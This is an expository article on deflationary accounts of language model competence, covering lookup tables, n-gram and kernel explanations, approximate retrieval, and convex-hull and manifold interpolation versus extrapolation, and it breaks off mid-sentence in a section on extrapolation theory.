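# Interpolation, approximate retrieval and other deflationary accounts of language model competence

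## What a deflationary account says a language model does

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text. It computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, adds one piece, and repeats. In this way it produces answers, essays, software and mathematical proofs. Researchers disagree about the process behind these results. A deflationary account attributes a model's success to a process simpler than reasoning or understanding, such as filling in between training examples or reassembling stored answers. The choice of account matters in practice because a program that only reassembles stored answers should fail on problems whose answers nobody has written down.

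Philosophers use the word "deflationism" more broadly. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the view that language models have no mental states or capacities. A claim about computation is narrower, because someone could hold that a model interpolates and also has beliefs, much as people explain the same human action by both neurons and wishes.

### Next-token prediction and the stages of training

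Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 splitting "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model's input is a sequence of tokens called the context. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A last step converts the scores into a probability distribution. The software then picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again.

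Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in all this arithmetic. They start out random. At each step the training procedure takes a stretch of real text, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters a little so as to make that token more probable. The quantity it drives down is the loss:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

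Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If p were 1/8 every time, the loss would be log 8, and the perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, would be 8. This is the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Good prediction is also good compression, because a short code for a text uses few bits for the predictable parts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most current AI methods as ways of using a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, trained on a very large body of data. A sceptic could start from the same description, but Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, uses it to explain where the intelligence comes from.

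Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model produces whole outputs, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In the version that made chatbots usable, people ranked alternative answers, and developers trained a second model to imitate the rankings and supply the scores. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), developers now use reinforcement learning to teach models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to behave like assistants. It is also the usual way to make a reasoning model, which writes intermediate text before its answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that reasoning models arrived together with more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, which makes the effects hard to separate.

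Pretraining loss does not fully determine a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its early reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. An account that mentions only the statistics of pretraining text therefore leaves out something that affected the results. The account could still hold if reinforcement learning mostly improves access to what pretraining had already stored, but that claim needs its own evidence. A reasoning model also continues text it has just written, so its context can become very different from anything in the original data.

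### Memorising and generalising

A model has memorised an example when its answer depends on having stored that example, and it generalises when it answers correctly on inputs that were not in its training data. Neural networks can memorise a great deal. Millière and Buckner point to experiments in which networks learned the labels of huge sets of data points that the experimenters had labelled at random. No rule connected the inputs to their labels, so the networks had to memorise them. Because a model can score highly on its training data through storage alone, researchers measure generalisation on text that they have held back from training.

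By that measure recent models generalise, and increasingly well. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed, held-out sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Storing the test text cannot explain the fall if the text was truly absent from training, but less exact processes still can. Code resembles other code, so a program that matched new lines to similar old ones would also improve with more data and better matching.

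Grzankowski and colleagues point out that it is unclear how different a test item must be from the training data before success on it counts as generalising. Their example is false-belief tasks, short stories that test whether a reader can keep track of a character's mistaken belief. Changing only the names hardly makes a story new, and changing the plot and the beliefs makes it newer, but there is no agreed threshold. They think a deflationist should supply one, which seems right, because anyone who explains success by closeness to the training data needs a way to measure that closeness.

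### Why no model can be a plain lookup table

The simplest account is that the model stores inputs paired with outputs and looks up the answer. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the standard example, a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and so has no answer for 13 × 12.

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme version of this idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks from the conversations that begin A, B, C, and so on until the hour is up. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a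 toaster" because the programmers had thought of every reply. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block considered the objection that the list would be impossibly long. He assumed, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His main reply was that the machine need only be logically possible, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence. He added that physics might allow it, for instance if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible and can therefore store unlimited information in a small space. A version with a small vocabulary and a few tricks, he noted, would be easier still. A claim about real language models needs more than possibility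 in principle, because they have to fit on existing hardware.

For them the count is decisive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts of just 20 tokens is

50,000²⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

Training sets hold around 10¹³ tokens. (Millière and Buckner give 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 3.6 trillion for PaLM 2, both from 2023.) A text of that length contains at most 10¹³ different stretches of 20 tokens, so a table made from it would cover at most one in 10⁸¹ of the 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token contexts. Most of those contexts are gibberish that no user will ever type. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ for the grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and the table would cover at most one in 10¹⁷ of these, while real prompts are often far longer.

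The argument allows for some lookup, since famous passages recur many times in the training data and a model may well store them whole. It also leaves open how intelligent a table could be. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects to Block that an automatic procedure could turn an intelligent program into an equivalent table, in which case the table might deserve whatever credit the program did. For language models, the missing entries matter more. Nobody has written a reply to most of the contexts a model receives, so something in the model has to produce one.

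An experiment by Li and colleagues, which Yetman describes, supports the same point on a small scale. They trained a language model only on move sequences from the board game Othello and withheld a quarter of the game tree. When they tested the model on ordinary games, including lines of play from the missing quarter, it chose legal moves 99.98% of the time. Exact lookup cannot do that, though some form of matching to similar positions perhaps could. The serious deflationary accounts start from how a model handles contexts it has not seen.

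### Four accounts and one prompt

According to the interpolation account, training fits a smooth function to the examples, and the model answers a new input with the function's value at a point between them. "Between" can have several senses here. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024), called language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset".

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram model predicts the next token from how often each token followed such sequences in the training text. According to the n-gram account, a large language model's predictions are close to those an n-gram model would make.

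On one deflationary account, a trained network does something equivalent to kernel regression or nearest-neighbour prediction. Kernel regression uses a function called a kernel to score how similar a new input is to each training example, then adds up the examples' answers, weighted by those scores. Nearest-neighbour prediction uses only the closest example or the closest few.

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) uses the term "approximate retrieval" for reconstructing a likely completion word by word from training text, without exact lookup or principled search. Because it reconstructs text, the process can produce combinations nobody wrote and cannot guarantee to return a stored answer intact.

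A toy case shows how these differ. Suppose the training set is six sentences: "the tired cat slept" three times, "the brown dog barked" twice and "the old dog slept" once. The prompt is "the tired dog", adapted from an example in Nguyen (2024), *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*. That phrase never occurs in the training set, so a lookup table returns nothing.

The n-gram rule for a token t after a context C is a ratio of counts:

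R(t | C) = #{C t} / #{C *}

For the full prompt, "the tired dog", the ratio is 0/0. Nguyen's rules avoid this by dropping some tokens of the context or letting them match any token, which is written as a star. "The * dog" is followed by "barked" in two cases out of three, while "the tired *" is followed by "slept" every time.

For kernel regression, let the similarity of two contexts be the share of positions at which their tokens match. Every training sentence matches the prompt in two of three positions, so all six get equal weight and "slept" wins four to two. Under this measure, all six are also tied as nearest neighbours. If a finer kernel scored "old" as closer to "tired" than "brown" is, "the old dog" would be the nearest neighbour and the prediction would be "slept".

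Interpolation requires each context to have a position. Training might arrange the contexts on a scale of weariness, with the brown dog at 0, the old dog at 0.6 and the tired cat at 1. The tired dog would then fall at about 0.9, between two examples that both ended in "slept", so the curve would give "slept". If training instead arranged the contexts by species, the neighbours would be the other dogs and the answer would be much less certain.

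Approximate retrieval probably also gives "slept", by retrieving the familiar phrase about the cat. This is uncertain because Kambhampati offers no formula for which stored text a prompt will retrieve. He does offer a test, which is to replace the meaningful names in a problem with arbitrary ones while keeping the logic the same. If the model relies on approximate retrieval, its performance should drop.

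In each case the output depends mostly on a measure of similarity, or kernel. Yetman illustrates this with a crude translator that compares English words by their pairs of adjacent letters. It has stored "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*. The unseen word "kitty" shares "ki", "it" and "tt" with "kitten" and nothing with "cat", so the translator outputs *chaton*. Yetman argues that such stored features are representations of the input, and that approximate retrieval is therefore a way of using representations rather than an alternative to having them. Letter pairs represent very little about a word. But if the kernel had to track syntax or the state of an Othello board, it would contain much of what the deflationist hoped to do without.

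### Description and explanation

Suppose the model completes "the tired dog" with "slept". The rule that leaves the last word open matches this output. If the model had produced "barked", the rule that leaves the middle word open would have matched instead. Nguyen calls a match a description when someone finds a rule that agrees with the model after the fact, case by case. An explanation would let one predict in advance which rule will apply, and why. His best-known result is a description. On a collection of children's stories, the best-fitting n-gram rule and the model had the same most probable next token 79% of the time, but he picked that rule separately for each context, from a set of up to 378, by how close it came to the model's own prediction.

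Yetman's translator is bad, but we can fully explain what it does. All the letter pairs in "kite" also occur in "kitten", so anyone who knows the rule can predict that the program will translate "kite" as *chaton*, the French word for "kitten". A useful deflationary account should let us make predictions like this, including predictions of errors.

Grzankowski and colleagues observe that the phrase "it is just predicting the next token" fits whatever a model outputs, and that people apply it after the fact. The phrase names the task but doesn't explain how the model performs it. Completing "2 + 2 =" is both next-token prediction and arithmetic. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding from such a phrase that a model lacks some capacity. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it consists of hammers striking strings. *LLMs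 are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that using the phrase already involves choosing a level of description. Anyone who prefers it to "just multiplying numbers" has accepted that a higher-level description can be useful.

An account that fits every result gains support only when a bolder account's prediction fails, and it can't explain why a model solved one problem and missed another. Evidence shifts the odds between two accounts by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the result. Suppose that under one account, a model is equally likely to succeed or fail on a new problem, since it may or may not have found something similar in its training data. Under a rival account, the probability of success is 0.9. If the model succeeds, the odds shift towards the rival by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. If it fails, they shift towards the first account by a factor of 0.5/0.1, or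 5.

The same standard applies to people who credit models with understanding. If they attribute every success to competence and every failure to something interfering with it, they too have ruled nothing out. Some explanations of this kind are justified, because they can be tested. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and colleagues attribute the error to tokens, because the model receives the word in chunks and has no direct access to its letters. This explanation predicts trouble with other spelling tasks and none with tasks where letters do not matter.

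## Do new inputs fall outside the training data?

A model can interpolate only if its new inputs lie between its training examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that they almost never do, at least under a standard geometrical definition of "between". The geometry is mostly correct, apart from one misstated theorem. But it has less bearing on the dispute about language models than the title suggests, and it does not by itself refute the interpolation account.

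### The convex hull

The definition rests on the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. A point x lies in the hull of x₁ … x_N if there are weights αᵢ such that

x = Σ αᵢxᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ = 1

A prediction counts as interpolation if the point is inside the hull or on its boundary, and as extrapolation otherwise. In two dimensions, the hull is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the training points. For example, three training points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) form a triangle. The point (1, 1) equals ½(0, 0) + ¼(4, 0) + ¼(0, 4), so it lies inside. The points (3, 3) and (4.1, 0) both lie outside, even though (4.1, 0) is only 0.1 from a training point, because the definition doesn't take distance into account.

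An image can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, so a colour photograph 32 pixels square is a point in 3,072 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues claimed that above about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of any dataset of realistic size. This is because high-dimensional shapes have nearly all their volume close to the surface. The outermost 5% of the radius contains about 10% of the area of a flat disc, but 99.4% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball. A new point is therefore almost certain to lie near the surface, where a limited sample leaves most of the space uncovered.

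The idea predates 2021. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses the same definition and notes that generalisation on data of high intrinsic dimension requires extrapolation, even when training and test data come from the same distribution. It credits the point to *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a 2009 textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman.

### Flat dimension and manifold dimension

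One objection is that real images do not fill their 3,072 dimensions. If photographs of one object vary only with the camera angle and the lighting, they lie on a curved surface, or manifold, of very few dimensions. With so few dimensions, new photographs might fall inside the hull of the training data.

Balestriero and colleagues tested this with artificial data. They placed points along a curve, which has a manifold dimension of 1, and bent the curve through more and more dimensions of the surrounding space. The number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially. When they placed data from a flat four-dimensional space inside larger and larger spaces, the number did not change. They concluded that this number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing all the data.

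This is because weighted averages follow the straight lines between points. If every image had the same black border, every average of images would have it too, so the border pixels would not make it harder for a new image to fall among those averages. But when a curve keeps turning in new directions, the straight lines between its points leave the curve, and a new point on the next bend falls outside the averages of the existing points.

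Whether a new point falls outside the training data depends on the shape of the data as well as the number of flat dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives the example of points on a circle. A circle fits in a two-dimensional plane, but no point on it is a weighted average of other points on it, so a new point falls outside the sample however large the sample is. On a straight line, a new point falls outside only if it lies beyond either end of the sample, which happens about 0.2% of the time with 1,000 random training points.

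### Tests on images

Balestriero and colleagues measured how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images for three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They varied the number of dimensions by cropping the centre of each image or by blurring and shrinking it. With both methods, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, and was negligible long before they reached the full number of pixels.

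A network might still represent images in a way that puts new ones between old ones. To check, they passed the images through ResNet18, an image-recognition network that turns each picture into 512 numbers, or features, before classifying it, and picked 10, 20 or 30 of these features at random. For comparison, they used an untrained copy of the network and a random linear projection of the pixels.

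| Test images inside the hull | Trained, 10 features | Trained, 20 features | Trained, 30 features | Untrained, 30 features | Random projection, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% | 3% | 22% |

An image outside the hull in 30 features is also outside it in all 512, because a weighted average of training images that matches the image in all 512 features also matches it in any 30 of them. Training did not reliably bring more test images inside the hull. For CIFAR and ImageNet, the trained features put more test images inside the hull than a random projection did at 10 dimensions, but fewer at 20 and 30.

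Yousefzadeh (2021) had reported much the same about nine months earlier in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*. In pixel space, all the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the convex hull of their training sets. The CIFAR-10 test images also lay outside the hull in the space of 64 features that a trained ResNet computed just before classification.

### The theorem and its correction

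To support the measurements, Balestriero and colleagues stated a theorem about random points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. It says that a new point almost certainly lies inside the hull of N samples if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is below. At d = 100 this threshold is about 10¹³. At d = 30 it is only 2¹⁵/30, or about 1,100, yet in the experiments most or all of the test images lay outside the hull of 50,000 or more training images. Image features are not spread evenly through a ball, so this mismatch alone is weak evidence against the theorem. But a short argument shows that the theorem is wrong for balls too.

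Suppose a new point x is a weighted average of the training points. Then at least one training point y must reach as far as x does in the direction of x, because an average cannot exceed all the numbers that go into it. For a given y, the positions of x that meet this condition fill a smaller ball, whose diameter is the line from the centre to y. Its radius is at most half that of the large ball, so it takes up at most 1/2^d of the volume. Adding this up over N training points gives

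P(x inside the hull) ≤ N/2^d

With d = 30 and N = 50,000, the probability is at most 0.00005. The theorem as printed would put it close to 1.

It cites Bárány and Füredi (1988), *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*. Their result appears to concern a different event, in which all N points are in convex position, meaning that none of them lies in the hull of the others. Any one of the N points could fall inside that hull, so the bound becomes N²/2^d, which stays small until N approaches 2^(d/2). Similarly, a room needs far fewer people before two of them are likely to share a birthday than before one of them is likely to share yours.

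Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, proved that the number of samples from a d-dimensional ball has to grow roughly as d^(d/2) for a single new point to fall inside their convex hull. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, showed that with about (d/2x)^(d/2) samples, the new point lies inside with probability e^(−x). When that probability reaches one half, about half of the samples also lie inside the hull of the rest, so convex position, where no sample lies inside the hull of the others, fails at a much smaller sample size.

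The threshold depends on the distribution. The 2018 paper gives one for Gaussian data, which form a bell curve in every direction. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) reports the threshold that Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid proved for a solid cube. These thresholds are limits for large d, so the numbers below are only rough approximations.

| Distribution of the data | Samples needed | At d = 30 | At d = 100 |
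|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, as misstated in 2021 | 2^(d/2)/d | 1,100 | 10¹³ |
| Gaussian | e^(d/2) | 3 million | 5 × 10²¹ |
| Solid cube | 2.139^d | 8 billion | 10³³ |
| Ball, corrected | d^(d/2) | 10²² | 10¹⁰⁰ |

The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion, since it takes even more data than the paper states for new inputs to fall within the hull. It also matters for language models, which train on around 10¹³ tokens. A reader who trusted the printed formula might wrongly conclude that this is just about enough data to interpolate in 100 dimensions.

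The Gaussian formula fits the image experiments better, though only loosely. It gives a threshold of about 150 samples at 10 dimensions, 22,000 at 20 and 3 million at 30. With 50,000 training images, most test points were inside the hull at 10 dimensions and few were at 30, which is consistent with the formula. But only 26% of ImageNet's test images were inside the hull at 20 trained features, even though its million training images far exceed the threshold of 22,000.

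The word "always" in the title is too strong. The claim fails for data in a low-dimensional flat space. It can also fail when the training points are scattered far more widely than the test points, because the usual result assumes that both have about the same spread. The 2018 paper includes a case of this second kind in which about 3d log d samples are enough for interpolation, or about 1,400 at d = 100.

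### How far outside the hull

The definition ignores distance, so a test image could be only slightly outside the hull. Yousefzadeh measured the distance from each test image to the closest weighted average of training images. In the pixel space of CIFAR-10, this distance ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter and averaged 10%. When he randomly shuffled the pixels, it became orders of magnitude larger. So real test images are outside the hull, but much closer to it than unrelated points would be.

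Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with its closest point on the hull. A trained network's accuracy dropped from above 90% to 33%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models work well inside the hull and badly beyond it, since the network did far better on the original images, which were outside the hull. The comparison is not quite fair, because the substitutes are blends of several photographs and people find them hard to recognise too. But it does show that the distance between the test images and the hull is more than a technicality in pixel space.

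The gap seems to matter less in feature space. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, studied the 64 features of a trained network and found that most test images were relatively close to the hull and far from any decision boundary, the border where the network's answer changes. A typical image could therefore probably be moved onto the hull without changing its label. Ambiguous images were close to a boundary and far from the hull. Distance from the training data may therefore partly indicate how difficult an image is, even where hull membership does not.

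Results on a table of credit data suggest the same. Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that 46% of the test points in the FICO dataset, from a 2018 competition, lay inside the hull, and that the rest lay outside it by an average of only 1.5% of its diameter. A simple model had won that competition, and they suggested that deep networks have an advantage where more extrapolation is necessary. This is a hypothesis at best, because it rests on two datasets that differ in many other ways.

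A network's behavior outside the hull depends on more than the data. *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) uses polynomials to argue this. Suppose a polynomial of the lowest possible degree separates two groups of training points. Changing its course outside the hull while keeping it nearly the same inside requires raising its degree, which means adding parameters. Many different curves then fit the training points equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the model learns. The same is true to a lesser extent inside the hull, wherever there are gaps between the examples.

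### Three meanings of interpolation

Much of the dispute arises because "interpolation" has three meanings. Convex-hull interpolation means predicting at a weighted average of training points. Manifold interpolation, the sense Chollet has in mind, means predicting at a point between training examples along a curved surface that the model has learned. Statisticians also say that a model interpolates when it has zero training error, because its curve then passes through every training example. Balestriero and colleagues explicitly set this last meaning aside.

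A new input can lie between training points along a curve and still fall outside their convex hull. Suppose two training points lie on a circle of radius 1, at 0° and 20°, and a new point lies at 10°. The new point is halfway between the others along the arc, but it is outside their hull by about 1.5% of the radius, because the straight line between them passes slightly inside the circle. Zero training error is a third, separate property. A network that has memorised random labels fits every training example but does no better than chance on new ones, wherever they lie.

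Yousefzadeh considered whether networks learn a low-dimensional manifold on which test images fall inside the convex hull of the training images, and reported no sign of one. His measurements are evidence against a learned space in which test images are weighted averages of training images. They do not rule out interpolation along a curved surface, where a point can lie between training points and still be outside their hull.

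### What follows about extrapolation

When critics say that a model cannot extrapolate, they usually mean that it fails on kinds of problems it has not met in training. A new photograph of a cat lies outside the hull of all earlier photographs, but it is still a familiar kind of problem. Yousefzadeh distinguished moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope, and claimed only that image classifiers do the first. Beyond that scope, classifiers can fail badly. For example, Yousefzadeh and Mollick mention that a network trained on everyday objects may classify a scan of a liver as a truck with 100% confidence.

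The hull also doesn't help to choose between accounts of how a model works. A nearest-neighbour program extrapolates by this definition, since it too has to classify test images outside the hull, and it often does so correctly. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that it does more than match new cases to old ones.

The evidence does support the more limited conclusion, also drawn by Balestriero and colleagues, that hull membership cannot predict a model's successes and failures if nearly every test point is outside the hull. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that the hull is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, because a point just outside it but near known examples may be easier than a point inside it where examples are sparse. The same paper maintains that points outside the hull are harder in most practical cases. That may well hold for data with few dimensions,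 where a good share of test points fall on each side, but in high dimensions almost no test points fall inside the hull to compare with those outside. Balestriero and colleagues called for better geometrical definitions that track performance.

### When the inputs are tokens

All of these experiments used images or tables of numbers. Text is different because tokens are discrete, so there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". If the vocabulary were numbered and the numbers treated as coordinates, a token would lie between two others merely because of the numbering.

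A more neutral encoding gives each token its own coordinate at each position in the context, with a 1 for the token that is present and 0 for the others. Under this encoding, no context is a weighted average of other contexts. For "the tired dog" to be an average of training phrases, every phrase with nonzero weight would need to match it in every position, so each would have to be "the tired dog" itself. Interpolation in the hull is therefore exact lookup, and every new prompt counts as extrapolation, even one that differs from a training sentence by a single name.

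Balestriero and colleagues used the corners of a cube for a similar purpose, since no corner lies in the hull of the others. Corners also show that volume can be misleading, because a hull can fill nearly the whole cube and still exclude every corner not used to build it. Chakraborti and colleagues report that, in d dimensions, about 1.213^d randomly chosen corners are enough to fill nearly the whole cube, or some 240 million at d = 100.

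The question becomes meaningful again inside a language model, because the model turns each token and its context into a list of continuous numbers. If those lists were roughly Gaussian, the hull of 10¹³ training contexts would cover new ones in up to about 60 dimensions. Large models use thousands of dimensions, so almost all new contexts would fall outside the hull there too, unless training had confined the lists to a flat region of a few dozen dimensions.

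## Interpolation in a learned space

François Chollet explains neural networks in terms of manifold interpolation, in which new inputs fall between training examples along a curved surface. His account assumes that real data lie on such a surface and that training finds a good approximation to it.

### The manifold hypothesis

Chollet explains the idea in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (third edition, 2025), using the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each image is a 28 × 28 grid of brightness values from 0 to 255, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images. Very few of them look like digits, but small changes can gradually turn any digit into any other, and every image along the way still looks like handwriting. The digits therefore lie on a low-dimensional manifold. According to the manifold hypothesis, the same is true of all natural data, including faces, voices and language.

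Averaging the pixels of two digit images usually doesn't produce a digit, but a path between them along the manifold of digit images stays among plausible digits. A network that has learned the manifold's shape can therefore relate a new digit to its neighbours in a way that averaging pixels can't.

In Chollet's account, a network computes a smooth function, because gradient descent has to be able to calculate its slope. Training gradually bends this function towards the examples. If training continues long enough, the network memorises them, but before then its function passes through a stage where it roughly follows the manifold. At that stage, the network gives new inputs between the examples answers between the known answers, which are correct as long as the true answer also changes smoothly. Where examples are sparse or a new input lies far from all of them, nothing keeps the function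 close to the truth. For example, an image classifier may label a leopard-print sofa as a leopard.

Chollet calls this local generalisation. It covers variation that the training data sampled densely, such as camera angles and lighting. He thinks people can also achieve "extreme generalization", using abstraction and reasoning to handle situations they have little or no data about. A network that learned to land a rocket on the moon by curve fitting would need thousands or millions of trial launches, while engineers can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts.

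### A store of programs

Chollet's October 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* applies the idea to language models. It starts from word2vec, a 2013 Google system that gave each word a position in a high-dimensional space. The same shift in that space led from many male nouns to their female equivalents, so king − man + woman came out close to queen. Such a shift works like a very small program that takes in one word and returns another.

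On this view, a language model stores millions of much more complex programs of this kind. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the instruction is a key that selects a program, and the poem and Shakespeare's name are the program's inputs. A slightly different instruction selects a nearby point and so a slightly different program. Because the store is continuous, users can retrieve more than the facts and programs stored in training, including blends of them. Some of these blends are useful and others are false or meaningless, so the same process explains both generalisation and hallucination. Chollet offers this picture as one mental model among several.

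The interpolation account explains why rewording a prompt can change the answer. Chollet also argues that users wouldn't need to search for good wordings if models understood what they were asked. Sensitivity to wording is weak evidence against understanding, since people also answer differently when a question is reworded.

Chollet's textbook makes a bolder claim, that networks with fixed parameters have "zero ability to recombine what they know at test time". This seems to conflict with one of his own examples, in which a user asks how to sort a list in Python and wants the answer in a pirate's voice. He describes the model as retrieving the knowledge and then running a style program on it, which looks like recombining two stored things. He could reply that the training data contain so many answers in assumed voices that this combination is familiar. A better test would use combinations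 known to be absent from the training data.

Chollet also limits the account to static models. He thinks systems that search or keep learning while they work on a problem can go beyond it. He saw "signs of genuine fluid intelligence" in OpenAI's reasoning model o3 after its results on his ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024. Applying the account to current reasoning models therefore goes further than he does.

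### When dense sampling is enough

Interpolation may be less of a limitation than Chollet suggests. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that brains and artificial networks fit the world directly, without finding the simple rules behind it. If experience covers situations widely and densely enough, almost every new situation falls between old ones, and a system that can only interpolate will rarely fail.

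Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a network that reduces the 145,200 pixel values of a photograph to 128 numbers, so that pictures of the same person end up close together. After training on 200 million images of 8 million people, it could recognise people who were not in its training data, with 95–99% accuracy on common benchmarks. Hasson and colleagues maintain that the same network would do worse on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones.

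They list five requirements for this to work. The world must have structure, the sample must be wide and dense, the model must have enough dimensions to encode the data, its training objective must be right, and something must keep it from fitting noise. To show why structure matters, they compare a network trained on random labels with the same network trained on the correct ones. It got nearly 100% of its training examples right both times, but generalised only with the correct labels. So a network can fit its training data almost perfectly and still generalise, though Chollet's description of training might suggest otherwise.

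This version is as deflationary about people as about machines, so someone who accepts it can't cite interpolation as what separates models from human perception. Hasson and colleagues do grant that direct-fit models still fell short on some high-level cognitive tasks. Later support also concerns perception, with simulations in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* suggesting that direct fit is a viable way to learn to see.

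For language, the difficulty is the amount of data interpolation needs. Placing ten examples along each dimension of a manifold takes 1,000 examples in three dimensions and 10¹³ in thirteen, which is about the number of tokens in a large training set. Smooth functions need fewer examples, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model could avoid this by learning each kind of variation separately, which would take only 130 examples in thirteen dimensions, and combining what it had learned. But Chollet says static networks lack this kind of recombination.

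### Outside the interval

A small network shows what happens beyond the data. Many networks are built from units that compute max(0, z), called ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Suppose the task is to learn x² from the four points x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. This network of three units fits them exactly:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2)

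Straight pieces join the four points on its graph. After x = 2 no further unit switches on, so the last piece continues forever with a slope of 5. A larger network of the same kind, fitted to 31 points spaced 0.1 apart, ends with a slope of 5.9.

| x | True value | Fitted to 4 points | Fitted to 31 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 6.503 | 6.750 | 6.505 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 100 | 44 | 50.3 |

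Denser sampling makes the error between the points about 100 times smaller, but it barely helps at x = 10.

Hasson and colleagues ran a similar test with a sine wave. They trained a network with about 180,600 adjustable weights on 10,000 points between −5 and 5, then tested it between −15 and 15. It was as accurate as the sine formula inside the training interval but failed outside it. They then replaced the wave beyond ±5 with an arbitrary curve from a random walk and trained the network on the whole range. The network fitted the new curve well, whereas the sine formula would have been wrong beyond ±5. Where the world follows no simple rule, a system that interpolates can therefore be more accurate than one that applies a rule outside the range where it holds.

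Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this straight continuation is general. Outside the training range, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their ReLU networks' predictions along any direction from the origin. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks of infinite width. Because their predictions became nearly linear, the networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. They did extrapolate linear functions when the training data covered every direction, but the errors were much larger when, for instance, some inputs had only positive values in training.

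Extrapolation can work for curved functions too, if the right curve is built into the model. A quadratic fitted to the four points above gives exactly 100 at x = 10. Xu and colleagues found that networks also extrapolated well when their units resembled the target function. They also studied networks that operate on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The shortest distance to a point can be found by adding the shortest distance to each neighbour to the length of the link from that neighbour, then taking the minimum. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Networks built this way predicted well on graphs of sizes and shapes not seen in training.

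A theory from September 2026 specifies how far one can go. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, consider functions of many variables that are holomorphic, which means extremely smooth, and that become smoother still in the later variables. The training inputs lie between −1 and 1 in every variable, and the test inputs between −ω and ω. Stable extrapolation is possible if the function's roughness falls off quickly enough from one variable to the next and

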